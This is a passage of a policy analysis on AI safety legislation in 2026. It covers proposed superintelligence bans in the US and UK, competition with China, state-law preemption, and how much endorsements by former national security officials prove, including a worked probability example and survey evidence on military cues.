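The bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced in September 2026 would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the ban Rice supports would end once the two conditions held. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would also pause work on today's most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some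 violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Rice could object to all of these provisions without contradicting the statement, but she could not consistently say that companies should be free to build superintelligence now.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, read the statement more mildly, writing that it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His reading has some merit, because a ban that ends when the developer has shown that its system is safe works much like a licence with a very demanding test. But the statement also requires the public's consent, which no company can obtain by testing a model, and it does not specify who would measure that consent.

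It is unclear whom the signers were addressing. Nolan took the statement as a call on the leading laboratories to halt. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he wanted to stigmatise the race to the point where "the U.S. government just steps in". Someone who wanted only to embarrass the companies and someone who wanted a criminal statute could both have signed sincerely. This vagueness probably explains why Rice and Bannon both signed.

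Others may claim more support than the signers gave, as Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, does in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He cites Mullen's and Rice's signatures as evidence of momentum behind an international ban, although the 30-word statement they signed does not mention other countries. Both may well favour an international ban, but they did not say so by signing the statement.

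#### The case for the statement and against it

The institute's preamble lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to national security risks and human extinction. Tegmark bases his argument on competition, much as former officials do when they argue for testing laws. He thinks the companies' leaders feel "an irresistible pressure to keep going", and a law could stop all of them at once, at least within one country. A poll by the institute found that 64 per cent of American adults thought developers should not build superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, though the result deserves some caution because the institute was polling on a proposal it campaigns for.

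Critics doubt that the danger is real or near. Nolan noted that experts disagreed on whether or when superintelligence would arrive. If the definition is narrow, supporters can reply that banning something impossible does no harm. But press accounts of the Sanders–Casar bill differ on whether a system would have to exceed human cognitive ability or merely match it, and the lower standard could cover a great deal of useful software.

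TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, telling an interviewer that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". To reliably prevent anyone from building superintelligence, a government would have to watch every large data centre, and few other powers over information technology would be as broad. Someone who fears extinction will accept the government having that power, but LeCun has no reason to, because he thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown.

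The statement also has little to do with the dangers that most former defence officials describe. A group that used an existing model to make a virus would not be developing superintelligence. Although Mullen and Rice asked for something that sounds stronger, their signatures therefore don't show that they support the testing laws that Sherwood-Randall and Easterly want.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI statute, but the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the country. ControlAI drafted the bill and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* explains that the bill identifies superintelligence by its effects, as an AI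 system capable of causing serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom. The bill would also allow the government to monitor and restrict "precursors", and require it to seek an international coalition for a ban.

More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence. They include 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Of those named, Butler is the closest to a security figure, since he led the 2004 inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Stan names no former defence minister, military officer or intelligence chief, but the full list is much longer than the one in the article.

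The signers nevertheless describe superintelligence as a "national and international security threat". They sit in Parliament and can vote for the bill, whereas in the United States the security argument comes largely from people who have left government and cannot vote on the bills there. The British signers' support therefore has some value even if they know nothing about weapons, although 70 members are far short of a majority in either House. In a Lords debate in January 2026, one peer had already asked ministers to prevent superintelligence on British soil and to champion an international prohibition (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

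The government refused to support the bill. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. The bill was due for its second reading, its first full debate, on 13 November. Private members' bills seldom become law without the government's help, and Mondaq thought this one unlikely to get much further.

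Burnham spoke in similar terms on 30 November, warning of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI moved towards building itself without human control, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. But his remedies were much milder than Sobel's. He set up a cabinet committee and promised to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how they managed risk. Incident reporting and independent checks are the two weakest kinds of measure, and for the time being he was asking companies to cooperate.

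### Policing a ban abroad

Miotti thinks superintelligence would threaten every country wherever it was built, so he accepts that it is not enough for a country to ban its own companies from building it and enforce the ban with inspectors and courts. He proposes bilateral agreements, "backed by credible deterrence", and wants Western governments to verify them through their control of advanced chips and computing power. He wants a coalition of strong countries, rather than a global regulator, to ban superintelligence at home and make sure that nobody else builds it.

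For an international ban to work, governments would have to agree on what to forbid before anyone had made it. Sobel's bill defines the systems it would ban by their capability to seriously damage British security, but inspectors cannot observe that capability until a system exists, and by then the ban has failed. The bill presumably covers precursors for this reason, but rival governments would have to agree on a list of them, and many precursors would have profitable ordinary uses.

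Next, inspectors would have to find the chips. The West has leverage here, but if recent allegations are right, restricted chips are already getting past existing controls. Lau and colleagues recount claims that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a large customer of Nvidia, helped to supply such chips to China. Rob Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that tighter controls and better enforcement against smuggling would improve America's position if it ever wanted a treaty.

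The same chips can run a customer-service chatbot or train a forbidden model, so finding a data centre does not reveal what it is being used for. No government is likely to let a rival read its companies' code, and the technology needed to check how the chips are used is still immature. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to develop this technology faster so that "mutually distrustful parties" could make agreements. They recommend preparing partly because they are unsure whether slowing AI down would be worthwhile.

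Deterrence would also require a punishment that frightens a nuclear-armed state without starting a war, and intelligence good enough to avoid punishing the wrong laboratory. Mullen's career is more relevant to this problem than to whether superintelligence is possible, so his views on deterrence would be useful, but the statement does not include them.

The politics are also unpromising. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. In November he and Xi Jinping did agree that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the two governments put nothing about it in writing. A ban on civilian research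 would be far more intrusive and would need much more than an oral agreement.

None of this rules out a domestic prohibition, but the 2025 statement does not indicate whether its signers would still want one if other countries carried on.

### Calls since October 2026

In the autumn, the prominent new calls for legislation came mainly from sitting politicians and company executives. One exception was *A Reckless Race to Superintelligence Is a Race Everyone Loses* (Santomauro, 2026), which appeared in a Nevada publication on 19 October and opened with lessons from the submarine force.

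In Congress, Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, in the weeks before the midterm elections, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. In September, shortly before a recess that would last through the elections, ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. The House left a day early, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that a new caucus on AI safety launched on 19 November with 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans.

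By early December, Congress had not enacted the audits Buchanan and Ball had requested, the standards in the September letter, or the bill developed from the draft Easterly had welcomed.

The new Congress will be somewhat friendlier. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. If every Democrat votes in favor, a bill will still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto from Trump would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 more votes in the House.

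Wiblin thinks a strong bill would struggle to get that many votes, or would lose most of its force in the attempt. He sees signs of very large majorities for kill switches, whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting, and he is more confident about requiring companies to secure their model weights against theft by China. Weber asked for that security requirement in 2024, when he endorsed SB 1047.

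## The security case against regulation

Weber supported SB 1047 partly because an adversary might steal an American model. Many opponents of such laws, including other former national security officials, also worry about an adversary, usually China, but they think rules on American developers would help it.

### The argument from competition

*AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, by American Global Strategies, is one of the fullest versions of the security case against regulation. The firm advises companies on geopolitics and draws on the experience of former national security leaders. Its chairman, Robert O'Brien, was Trump's national security adviser from 2019 to 2021.

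The argument starts from military and economic power. The firm thinks AI could soon matter more than nuclear weapons did, because it improves everything from logistics to missile defence. Intelligence agencies also rely on customised commercial models to find threats in huge amounts of data, so a law that makes those models worse also makes the agencies' tools worse. This is the best reason to treat a law on civilian companies as a defence matter.

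The next argument is about speed. The firm says that Chinese industry, despite the state's political control, is lightly regulated and can therefore work faster and more cheaply. A safety duty passed in Washington or Sacramento would bind American companies but not most of their Chinese rivals. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at "only six to nine months" and said that every month counts.

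The firm argues that state laws would make the delay worse. If each state writes its own rules, companies have to keep redesigning their compliance work, and investment falls. The firm concludes that the United States could lose its lead because of its own regulation, and that China would then export its technology and methods of control to much of the world. It wants Congress to pause conflicting state AI rules for five to ten years and write a light federal framework. It accepts that rules will be important in keeping American AI consistent with democratic values.

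Trump has used two versions of this argument. When he signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, he said the country needed one federal standard or China would "easily catch us", according to Security Management's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order, Attempting to Penalize States’ Regulatory Efforts*. By September 2026 he had stopped asking for a standard, and he wrote in a post quoted by Scripps News that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. This later position counts against any binding law, including the kind of federal law his earlier position supported.

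House Speaker Mike Johnson took the second position the same month. He said that industries can "self-regulate" and that hurried regulation would lose the race to China, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. *National Review* agreed that slowing down would leave the United States behind. Vice President JD Vance told companies worried about their own models, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." His advice is hard to reconcile with Johnson's argument. If the United States cannot slow down because China would carry on, an American company has the same problem with its American competitors. A law that binds all of them would at least remove the company's problem.

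### What the retired officers wrote

Robert Dees, a retired major general, also describes an AI arms race with China in *A retired general's warning* (2026), but his subject is control of the models the Pentagon uses. Anthropic had tried to rule out certain military uses of Claude, but the Pentagon insisted on using it for any lawful purpose. The relationship collapsed, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk.

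Dees concludes that the armed forces rent their AI from "a small number of unaccountable private firms", which have an effective veto over how the country uses it, while China and its partners can adapt open models such as DeepSeek's to military purposes without a vendor's permission. He wants Washington to invest in open-source models that the United States and its closest allies can control, inspect and deploy as they like. The government might build these itself or with research institutions.

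In the article, Dees objects to a company's acceptable-use policy, a private rule about what customers may do, and never discusses safety law. He warns that without "appropriate guardrails", Mythos would let cybercriminals attack freely, and he wants elected officials and accountable military leaders to decide how the armed forces use AI. His complaint about unaccountable companies is close to Susan Rice's and could be used to argue for regulation as easily as against it.

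Dees's remedy could still conflict with a safety law, depending on what he means by "open". To control a model, the Pentagon needs a copy of its weights and permission to change them, neither of which requires the developer to publish the weights. If the developer publishes them, China can download them too. A law that discouraged publication would conflict with Dees's remedy only if he wants the models to be public, and he does not distinguish between publishing the weights and giving them to the Pentagon privately.

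An opinion article in The Hill defends the public release of AI models more directly. It warns that Chinese open models such as Alibaba's Qwen are setting a global standard and could make other countries dependent on Chinese talent and capital. On this view, American restrictions on the most powerful closed models address the wrong threat.

In *China races ahead on AI*, retired Army officer Robert Maginnis (2025) supports federal preemption of state AI regulation. He praised Trump's December order because the United States "cannot afford to regulate itself into second place". But he also called for clear federal guardrails, warning that blocking the states would create a regulatory vacuum if Congress failed to act. He was mostly concerned with everyday harms, such as deepfakes, scams and unexplained loan decisions.

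Veterans' groups are also on both sides. CommonDefense.us signed the September letter asking for a federal floor, while Concerned Veterans for America signed Americans for Prosperity's January letter to Congress, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). In it, more than forty organisations, mostly free-market groups and trade associations, asked Congress to override certain state AI laws temporarily while it prepared a national framework. They wrote that differing state rules threaten national security but did not explain how. Their reasoning was about prices, start-ups and a few states setting rules for the whole country. The letter is therefore good evidence that a broad coalition supports preemption, but it does little to support the security argument.

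### How large the lead is

Sacks's figure is close to most of the estimates from 2026, which come from people with quite different views on regulation:

- In May, a Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026).
- In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* relayed an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of six to seven months between a leading Chinese model, GLM 5.3, and Claude Opus 5.5. Mozilla had put openly downloadable models three to six months behind in September, and Tom's Hardware thought the gap might grow to nine.
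- In December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* started from Epoch's average of seven months and added two, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months before release.

Other reports make the lead sound much smaller. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, described China as closing the gap quickly and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as nearly equal to Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state press, put the performance gap at about 3 per cent. These reports need not contradict the estimates of the lead in months, since closing the last few points on a test can take a long time. The choice of test also matters. In November the best American model scored 65 on one widely used index and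 the best Chinese model scored 47, but a recent change to the index's method had hurt the Chinese models slightly.

American Global Strategies cares as much about how many people use a country's AI as about which country has the best model, and China does better on usage. In the Businessweek article, seven models each built a website for a fictional coffee shop, and most of the sites worked fully. Building the site cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model.

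Safety law probably did not cause that difference, since OpenAI's budget model did the job for $4.35 under the same American laws. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* even argues that standards would help, because China will win "if no one uses U.S. technology" and people need a reason to trust that technology. This is plausible for hospitals and schools, but Polsia's founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem, so the obstacle for customers like him was cost rather than trust.

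People also disagree about whether the lead will last. American Global Strategies believes that the United States is "badly losing the talent war" and that China has half the world's AI engineers. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, replies that of 100 Chinese-born researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025. That answers a claim about researchers leaving, but 80,000 Hours notes that more of China's graduates now stay there to work, and Qian's figure does not count them. She is more convincing on electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but cannot use the surplus to train models without the advanced chips it lacks.

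### What safety duties would cost the lead

The competition argument is mostly about months of delay, and even a cheap test can hold up a release. Supporters of testing laws often reply on cost instead, saying that testing costs little compared with training. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so even a $5 million testing programme would have added less than 5 per cent to that cost.

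Some duties delay releases much more than others. Neither California nor New York requires state approval for a release. Writing plans and reports takes staff time, but it seems unlikely to use up a month of the lead. The 30- or 60-day review in the American AI Security Act is a serious delay against a seven-month lead. But the delays would not necessarily accumulate, because the company could train its next model while the agency checked the last one.

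A delayed release also deprives Chinese developers of something to copy. They can train their own models on an American model's answers, a method called distillation, and reuse techniques that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. By that estimate, the extra computing power alone should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead, but distillation cuts that lead by roughly 6.5 months.

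If American companies held each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also get the material they copy six months later, and the gap between the two countries' best public models might hardly change. The author concludes that such delays would probably preserve the true lead. The estimate depends on scarce evidence, including one Chinese company's experiments, so the exact number of months is not very reliable, but the reasoning is sound as long as copying remains important.

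Anthropic reports early evidence that new safeguards have reduced the amount of data copiers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects people to find ways round them. If the safeguards hold, delaying a release will barely slow Chinese developers, and will shorten the American lead by almost the full length of the delay. But the lead should also be longer to begin with, so the country could better withstand the delay.

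Rules that slow development itself are a greater threat to the lead. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate AI research, to use up a good part of the lead but not all of it. Even Amodei, who has called for a slower pace, wrote that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Johnson's objection is therefore reasonable against a long pause in one country, such as the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, but weak against requirements to report incidents.

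Some regulatory requirements help preserve the lead over China. A foreign intelligence service that stole a model's weights would immediately gain capabilities that might otherwise take it seven months to develop, without paying for the training. The requirement Weber praised, to protect models against theft, may slow a company's staff a little every day but could prevent that loss. Anyone who opposes regulation because of China therefore has a reason to make an exception for this requirement.

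#### Chips as another way to stay ahead

The United States can also protect its lead by limiting the technology China can build with. David Feith (2026), a former senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, told a Senate committee in June that export controls were important to preserving the country's advantages. If he is right, chip controls could make up for the time American companies spend on testing.

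Some recent evidence supports this. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to Lau and colleagues. Tom's Hardware relayed a report that the Chinese developer Zhipu had delayed releases because it had less access to such chips.

Former officials who worry about China do not agree on this either. O'Brien, in *America Cannot Surrender Its AI Dominance*, called President Biden's rule on chip exports a "last-minute sabotage" of Trump's second term that would stop American companies from leading in AI. His firm thinks controls on general-purpose AI technology "may already have outlived their usefulness". That view is consistent, because the firm expects the country that sells the most AI to win. The administration's chip policy is harder to reconcile with Sacks's view that every month counts. Lau and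 colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the H200, the main chip concerned. That many chips could affect the lead more than a 30-day test would.

The administration has also become more cautious. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two directives of June 2026, the executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum issued four days later. The Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic the same month, so officials were evidently willing to accept some delay when they considered a model dangerous enough.

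### The patchwork of state laws

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that signed the January letter, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In 2026 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cited 1,800 such bills. He had earlier told Congress that allowing a state-by-state patchwork would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot" as the race with China begins (Thierer, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*).

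These totals are a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers. Roughly one bill in nine became law in 2025, and CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* lists subjects as different as deepfakes, copyright, children's safety and access to housing. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws that overlap a good deal. A company that meets New York's reporting deadline should have little trouble meeting California's longer one, though the two states define incidents differently.

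The trade association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers all state AI laws and measures federal revenue, so it is almost no help in determining what a testing or reporting duty costs a frontier developer.

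Smaller companies have a stronger complaint. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which opposes broad preemption, grants that one federal rule would in principle spare start-ups high compliance costs. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association, gives the example of conflicting state laws that require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the information they could use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Those are online safety rules, however, and few start-ups would come under the frontier laws in any case, because of New York's revenue threshold and the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold.

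Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) replies that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs all cope with local rules. But those makers can sometimes sell a different version in each state, whereas a frontier developer trains one model for the whole country and would probably follow the strictest law everywhere. That lends some support to the January letter's point about accountability, since people in Texas cannot vote out California's legislature. That point is about democracy, though, and does not depend on China having an AI industry.

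Attempts to override the states have so far gone further than the security argument requires. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. The moratorium would have displaced a very broad range of state law and, as LawAI put it, "replaced it with nothing". Trump's December order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and made those with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. The American Security Project objected in *U.S. National Security Risks with Artificial Intelligence* that the order would weaken oversight of a technology that itself threatens national security. Even the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* had said that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that did not unduly restrict innovation.

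### Where the two sides differ

Sacks, Epoch and the Commerce Department all put the US lead at six to nine months. There is more disagreement about how much of it the country can safely give up. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Without one, opponents of a safety law can cite competition whatever the evidence shows, arguing that a small lead must be protected or that a large one should be extended.

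Better evidence could settle how burdensome compliance is, at least for existing laws. California's law has been in force since January 2026, so developers could publish how many staff hours compliance takes and whether it has delayed a release. That would be better evidence than the trade association's $600 billion figure.

The disagreement about values would remain. Johnson called losing the race to China "a threat to every single American". Sam Altman, whose company would gain from winning it, wrote that no amount of competitive pressure should justify recklessness. Someone who expects China to use superior AI to coerce other countries can reasonably accept a somewhat greater chance of an accident at home, but only if the leading country controls what it has built. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Scripps News that nobody benefits from a system that is out of control,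 and "the Chinese don't benefit either". His point is weaker for misuse, because having a well-controlled American model before China has one could still be worthwhile even if a few criminals abused it.

There is more agreement about which level of government should act than the fight over preemption suggests. American Global Strategies, Maginnis and the January signers ultimately want a federal framework, and Easterly and Sherwood-Randall want federal law too. The National Governors Association agreed in November that Washington should oversee national and international risks, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would also leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

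The order of events and the strength of the federal law remain in dispute. The January signers would suspend state laws first and give Congress time to write a framework, whereas the Heritage Foundation wants federal standards to come first. Congress might also do nothing in that time, as Maginnis feared. In December Fiefia objected even to a proposed three-year preemption, arguing that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

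## How much an endorsement proves, and whom it persuades

Former national security officials have argued both for and against AI safety laws, so a legislator learns little just from knowing that one of them supports a bill. An endorsement can be evidence that the bill is good, and it can change people's minds, but its persuasiveness does not always match its strength as evidence. A famous admiral who knows little about AI may persuade far more people than an unknown engineer who has read the whole bill.

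### What a defence career teaches

A typical endorsement combines several kinds of claim, and a career in defence or intelligence is better preparation for some than for others.

A former official's endorsement is most useful as evidence for claims about how adversaries behave, such as Weber's warning about foreign theft of AI systems. Officials who have spent years reading intelligence on other governments know things that outsiders do not. But an endorsement does not settle much by itself, since Feith and O'Brien both worked at the National Security Council and still disagree about chip exports to China.

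Only some former officials know how weapons programmes work. Weber and Sherwood-Randall do, and they can judge which step an amateur would fail at. An officer who spent thirty years in logistics probably can't, although a newspaper may call all three "defence officials".

Former officials mostly depend on the same sources as everyone else for information about what AI models can do. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite published experiments and the developers' own system cards, and Easterly repeats Anthropic's figures. A test result does not become more reliable when a former official quotes it. Someone who has seen classified tests of the models has another source, but cannot show the results to the public. Such knowledge also goes out of date quickly, as RAND's early exercise on biological attacks did.

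Whether a statute will work depends on its definitions, its penalties and who enforces it. Few officers have had to enforce a rule against an unwilling private company. Neuberger has helped to do so with railways and pipelines, and Easterly ran an agency that relied on cooperation and saw where cooperation fell short. Their experience is therefore more relevant to this question than a higher rank would be.

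Shanahan's time at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center is relevant to his claim that SB 1047 was practical, though a military office does not face customers, investors or a state attorney general. Mullen held a higher rank, but the statement he signed was about whether anyone can build superintelligence safely, and his knowledge of deterrence has little bearing on that.

The public may well rank the two men the other way round. In *Military Campaigns*, a study of endorsements in presidential elections, Golby, Dropp and Feaver (2012) expected four-star generals to carry more weight than two-star generals, and well-known officers more than obscure ones. Voters can easily recognise rank and fame, but few would know what the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center did.

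### Two endorsements out of how many?

Even a well-informed endorser is one of many people a bill's sponsor could have asked. Lawfare puts the number of living retired generals and admirals at about 7,500, not counting civilian former officials. If only one in a thousand of these officers would support a poor bill, a persistent sponsor could still find seven or eight.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a sponsor asks 40 former officials to endorse a bill. If the bill is poor, each has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing, perhaps after a hasty reading or as a favour. If it is good, the chance is still only 20 per cent, because most people are busy or prefer to stay out of politics. The sponsor then publishes two names without revealing how many others agreed or refused.

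If the bill is poor, the chance that nobody agrees is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent, and the chance that exactly one person agrees is 40 × 0.05 × 0.95³⁹, or about 27 per cent. The chance that at least two agree is therefore about 60 per cent. For a good bill, that chance is more than 99 per cent, so at least two endorsements are only about 1.7 times as likely if the bill is good. Someone who began by thinking the bill was equally likely to be good or poor should now put the chance that it is good at about 62 per cent.

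The result changes greatly with what the public knows about the people who were asked:

| What the public knows | Chance if the bill is poor | Chance if the bill is good | What this favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor asked two people and both agreed | 0.25% | 4% | A good bill, by 16 to 1 |
| The sponsor asked 40 and at least two agreed | 60% | Over 99% | A good bill, by 1.7 to 1 |
| The sponsor asked 40 and exactly two agreed | 28% | 0.65% | A poor bill, by 43 to 1 |
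| The sponsor asked 40 and exactly five agreed | 3.4% | 8.5% | A good bill, by 2.5 to 1 |

The same two names can thus be strong evidence for a bill, very weak evidence for it, or strong evidence against it. A good bill should have attracted about eight supporters out of 40, so 38 known refusals would be strong evidence against it. In practice the 38 would be weaker evidence, because some of them would never have opened the email. The most informative refusals come from people who read the bill and gave a reason, but sponsors have no incentive to publish those.

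The calculation also assumes that each person decides independently. If the second endorser signed only because the first was a friend, the second name adds no evidence, and the ratio falls from 1.7 to about 1.15.

Retired officers seem to recruit one another, at least in elections. In *Not Putting Their Money Where Their Mouth Is* (2021), Griffiths and Simon matched 1,340 endorsements of presidential candidates by 1,041 retired generals and admirals from 2004 to 2016 with the officers' campaign contributions. They concluded that about 10 officers endorsed for material gain and 193 to advance their political beliefs, and attributed the rest to solidarity with peers or acquaintances. In Defense One's *Let's Use Peer Pressure to End Political Endorsements by Retired Generals* (2020), Griffiths wrote that some 81 per cent endorsed after a nudge from peers.

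That figure appears to be the remainder after subtracting the other two groups, so it partly reflects a lack of evidence for other motives. Griffiths had more direct evidence from interviews with eight officers, who each said a friend had asked them to endorse and then to ask other friends. Armed Forces Journal's *Rank partisanship* describes a similar process from the organisers' side, in which a political operative tells a contact to "get some generals to sign this". However, the retired officers surveyed for *Speaking Out* (2023) reported only limited peer pressure. Both accounts could be right, since an officer may not think of a friend's request as pressure.

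Shanahan and Weber used different arguments in their statements on SB 1047, one about the bill's general balance and the other about theft, so they probably did more than sign a text that someone had sent them. But it is impossible to say which row of the table they belong in without knowing how many people Wiener's side approached. An open letter with hundreds of names has the same weakness if its organisers do not say how many people they invited.

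### What military messengers change

Researchers have tested how well the military can persuade people about elections, wars and climate change. None of the experiments described here concerned AI, so they are only an indirect guide to how much a retired general's support could help an AI bill.

#### Candidates and wars

Golby and colleagues surveyed 2,517 registered voters during the 2012 presidential campaign and randomly divided them into three groups. The first group said how it would vote. The second did so after reading that "most members of the military and veterans" supported Barack Obama, and the third after reading the same about Mitt Romney. Obama had 45 per cent support in the first group and 48 per cent in each of the others. The difference was probably chance, because it was not statistically significant and a message that the military preferred Romney is unlikely to have helped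 Obama.

Independents seemed more responsive. Obama's support among them rose from 32 to 41 per cent when they read that the military backed him, while Romney gained almost nothing from the equivalent message. Among independents who did not follow foreign policy closely, Obama gained 14 points. But independents made up only 12 per cent of the sample, or about a hundred people in each group. When Golby and colleagues also counted people who called themselves independent but leaned towards a candidate, the nine-point gain shrank to four and was no longer statistically significant.

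Veterans who read that the military supported Obama, however, were less likely to prefer him. They favoured Romney by 57 to 29 per cent, compared with 50 to 38 among veterans who read nothing. The Obama group included only 168 veterans, so this difference too could be chance. Veterans may also have known that most of their peers supported Romney and disliked a message they thought was false. A sponsor who exaggerates how many officers support a bill might provoke a similar reaction from the people who know the officers best.

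The military has a clearer influence on opinion about war. For *Listening to the Generals* (Golby, Dropp and Feaver 2013), the same researchers asked people whether the United States should use force in various situations. Some respondents were first told that military leaders favoured the action, some that military leaders opposed it, and some nothing about the military's view (Brookings, *Which Military Opinions To Listen To*). The survey covered 5,500 American adults in the summer of 2012, according to CNAS (2013), the think tank that published the study. Military opposition reduced support for using force by 7 percentage points, and military support raised it by 3. Republicans responded most. *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (Golby, Feaver and Dropp 2018) drew on nearly 12,000 interviews and again found that opposition moved opinion more than support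 did.

If the same imbalance exists in AI policy, a retired general's opposition will hurt a safety law more than a retired general's support will help it. Both effects may be smaller, though, because most people can see why a general would know whether an invasion is wise, but the connection to a software company's test reports is less obvious.

#### Climate change

Climate change is a closer comparison because the military is not the main authority on it either. *A call to arms for climate change* (Motta, Ralston and Spindel, 2021) describes an online experiment from May 2019 with about 1,700 American adults. Most read one of four short opinion articles, written by either a climate scientist or an ordinary soldier with ten years in the Army, about either environmental damage or national security. A control group read about the history of baseball.

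The soldier's article about national security had the clearest effect, mainly on conservatives. Among the most conservative readers, a predicted 38 per cent believed that humans cause climate change after reading it, compared with 16 per cent after reading the baseball article. A predicted 31 per cent considered climate change very or extremely dangerous, compared with 19 per cent, but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

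These numbers come from comparing an article on climate with an article on baseball, so they combine the effect of the soldier with the effect of the argument. *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, a 2019 experiment by Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, tested a wider range of sources. Its 1,850 respondents read an appeal about threats to either the environment or national security, from Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military officials or climate scientists. Appeals from military or Republican leaders could be more effective. Motta and colleagues add that the military leaders made Republicans in particular more likely to see climate change as a security threat.

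No version of the article in Motta and colleagues' experiment changed conservatives' support for climate policies such as limits on power-station emissions. This may be because the articles didn't recommend any policy, or because people may accept that a danger exists and still dislike a particular remedy. This distinction matters for AI legislation, because many people who fear the misuse of AI oppose the proposed laws. Motta and colleagues also caution that respondents answered immediately after reading, and that outside a survey they would soon hear the other side and might forget the article within days.

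#### Who might listen about AI

If these results carry over to this debate, former officers are more likely to influence Republicans and independents than Democrats. That would make them more useful in Congress than in California's Democratic-led legislature, because the 56 Democratic senators in the Congress that takes office in January 2027 will still need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. But the experiments measured the opinions of ordinary citizens, and senators also consider donors, party leaders and their own voting records.

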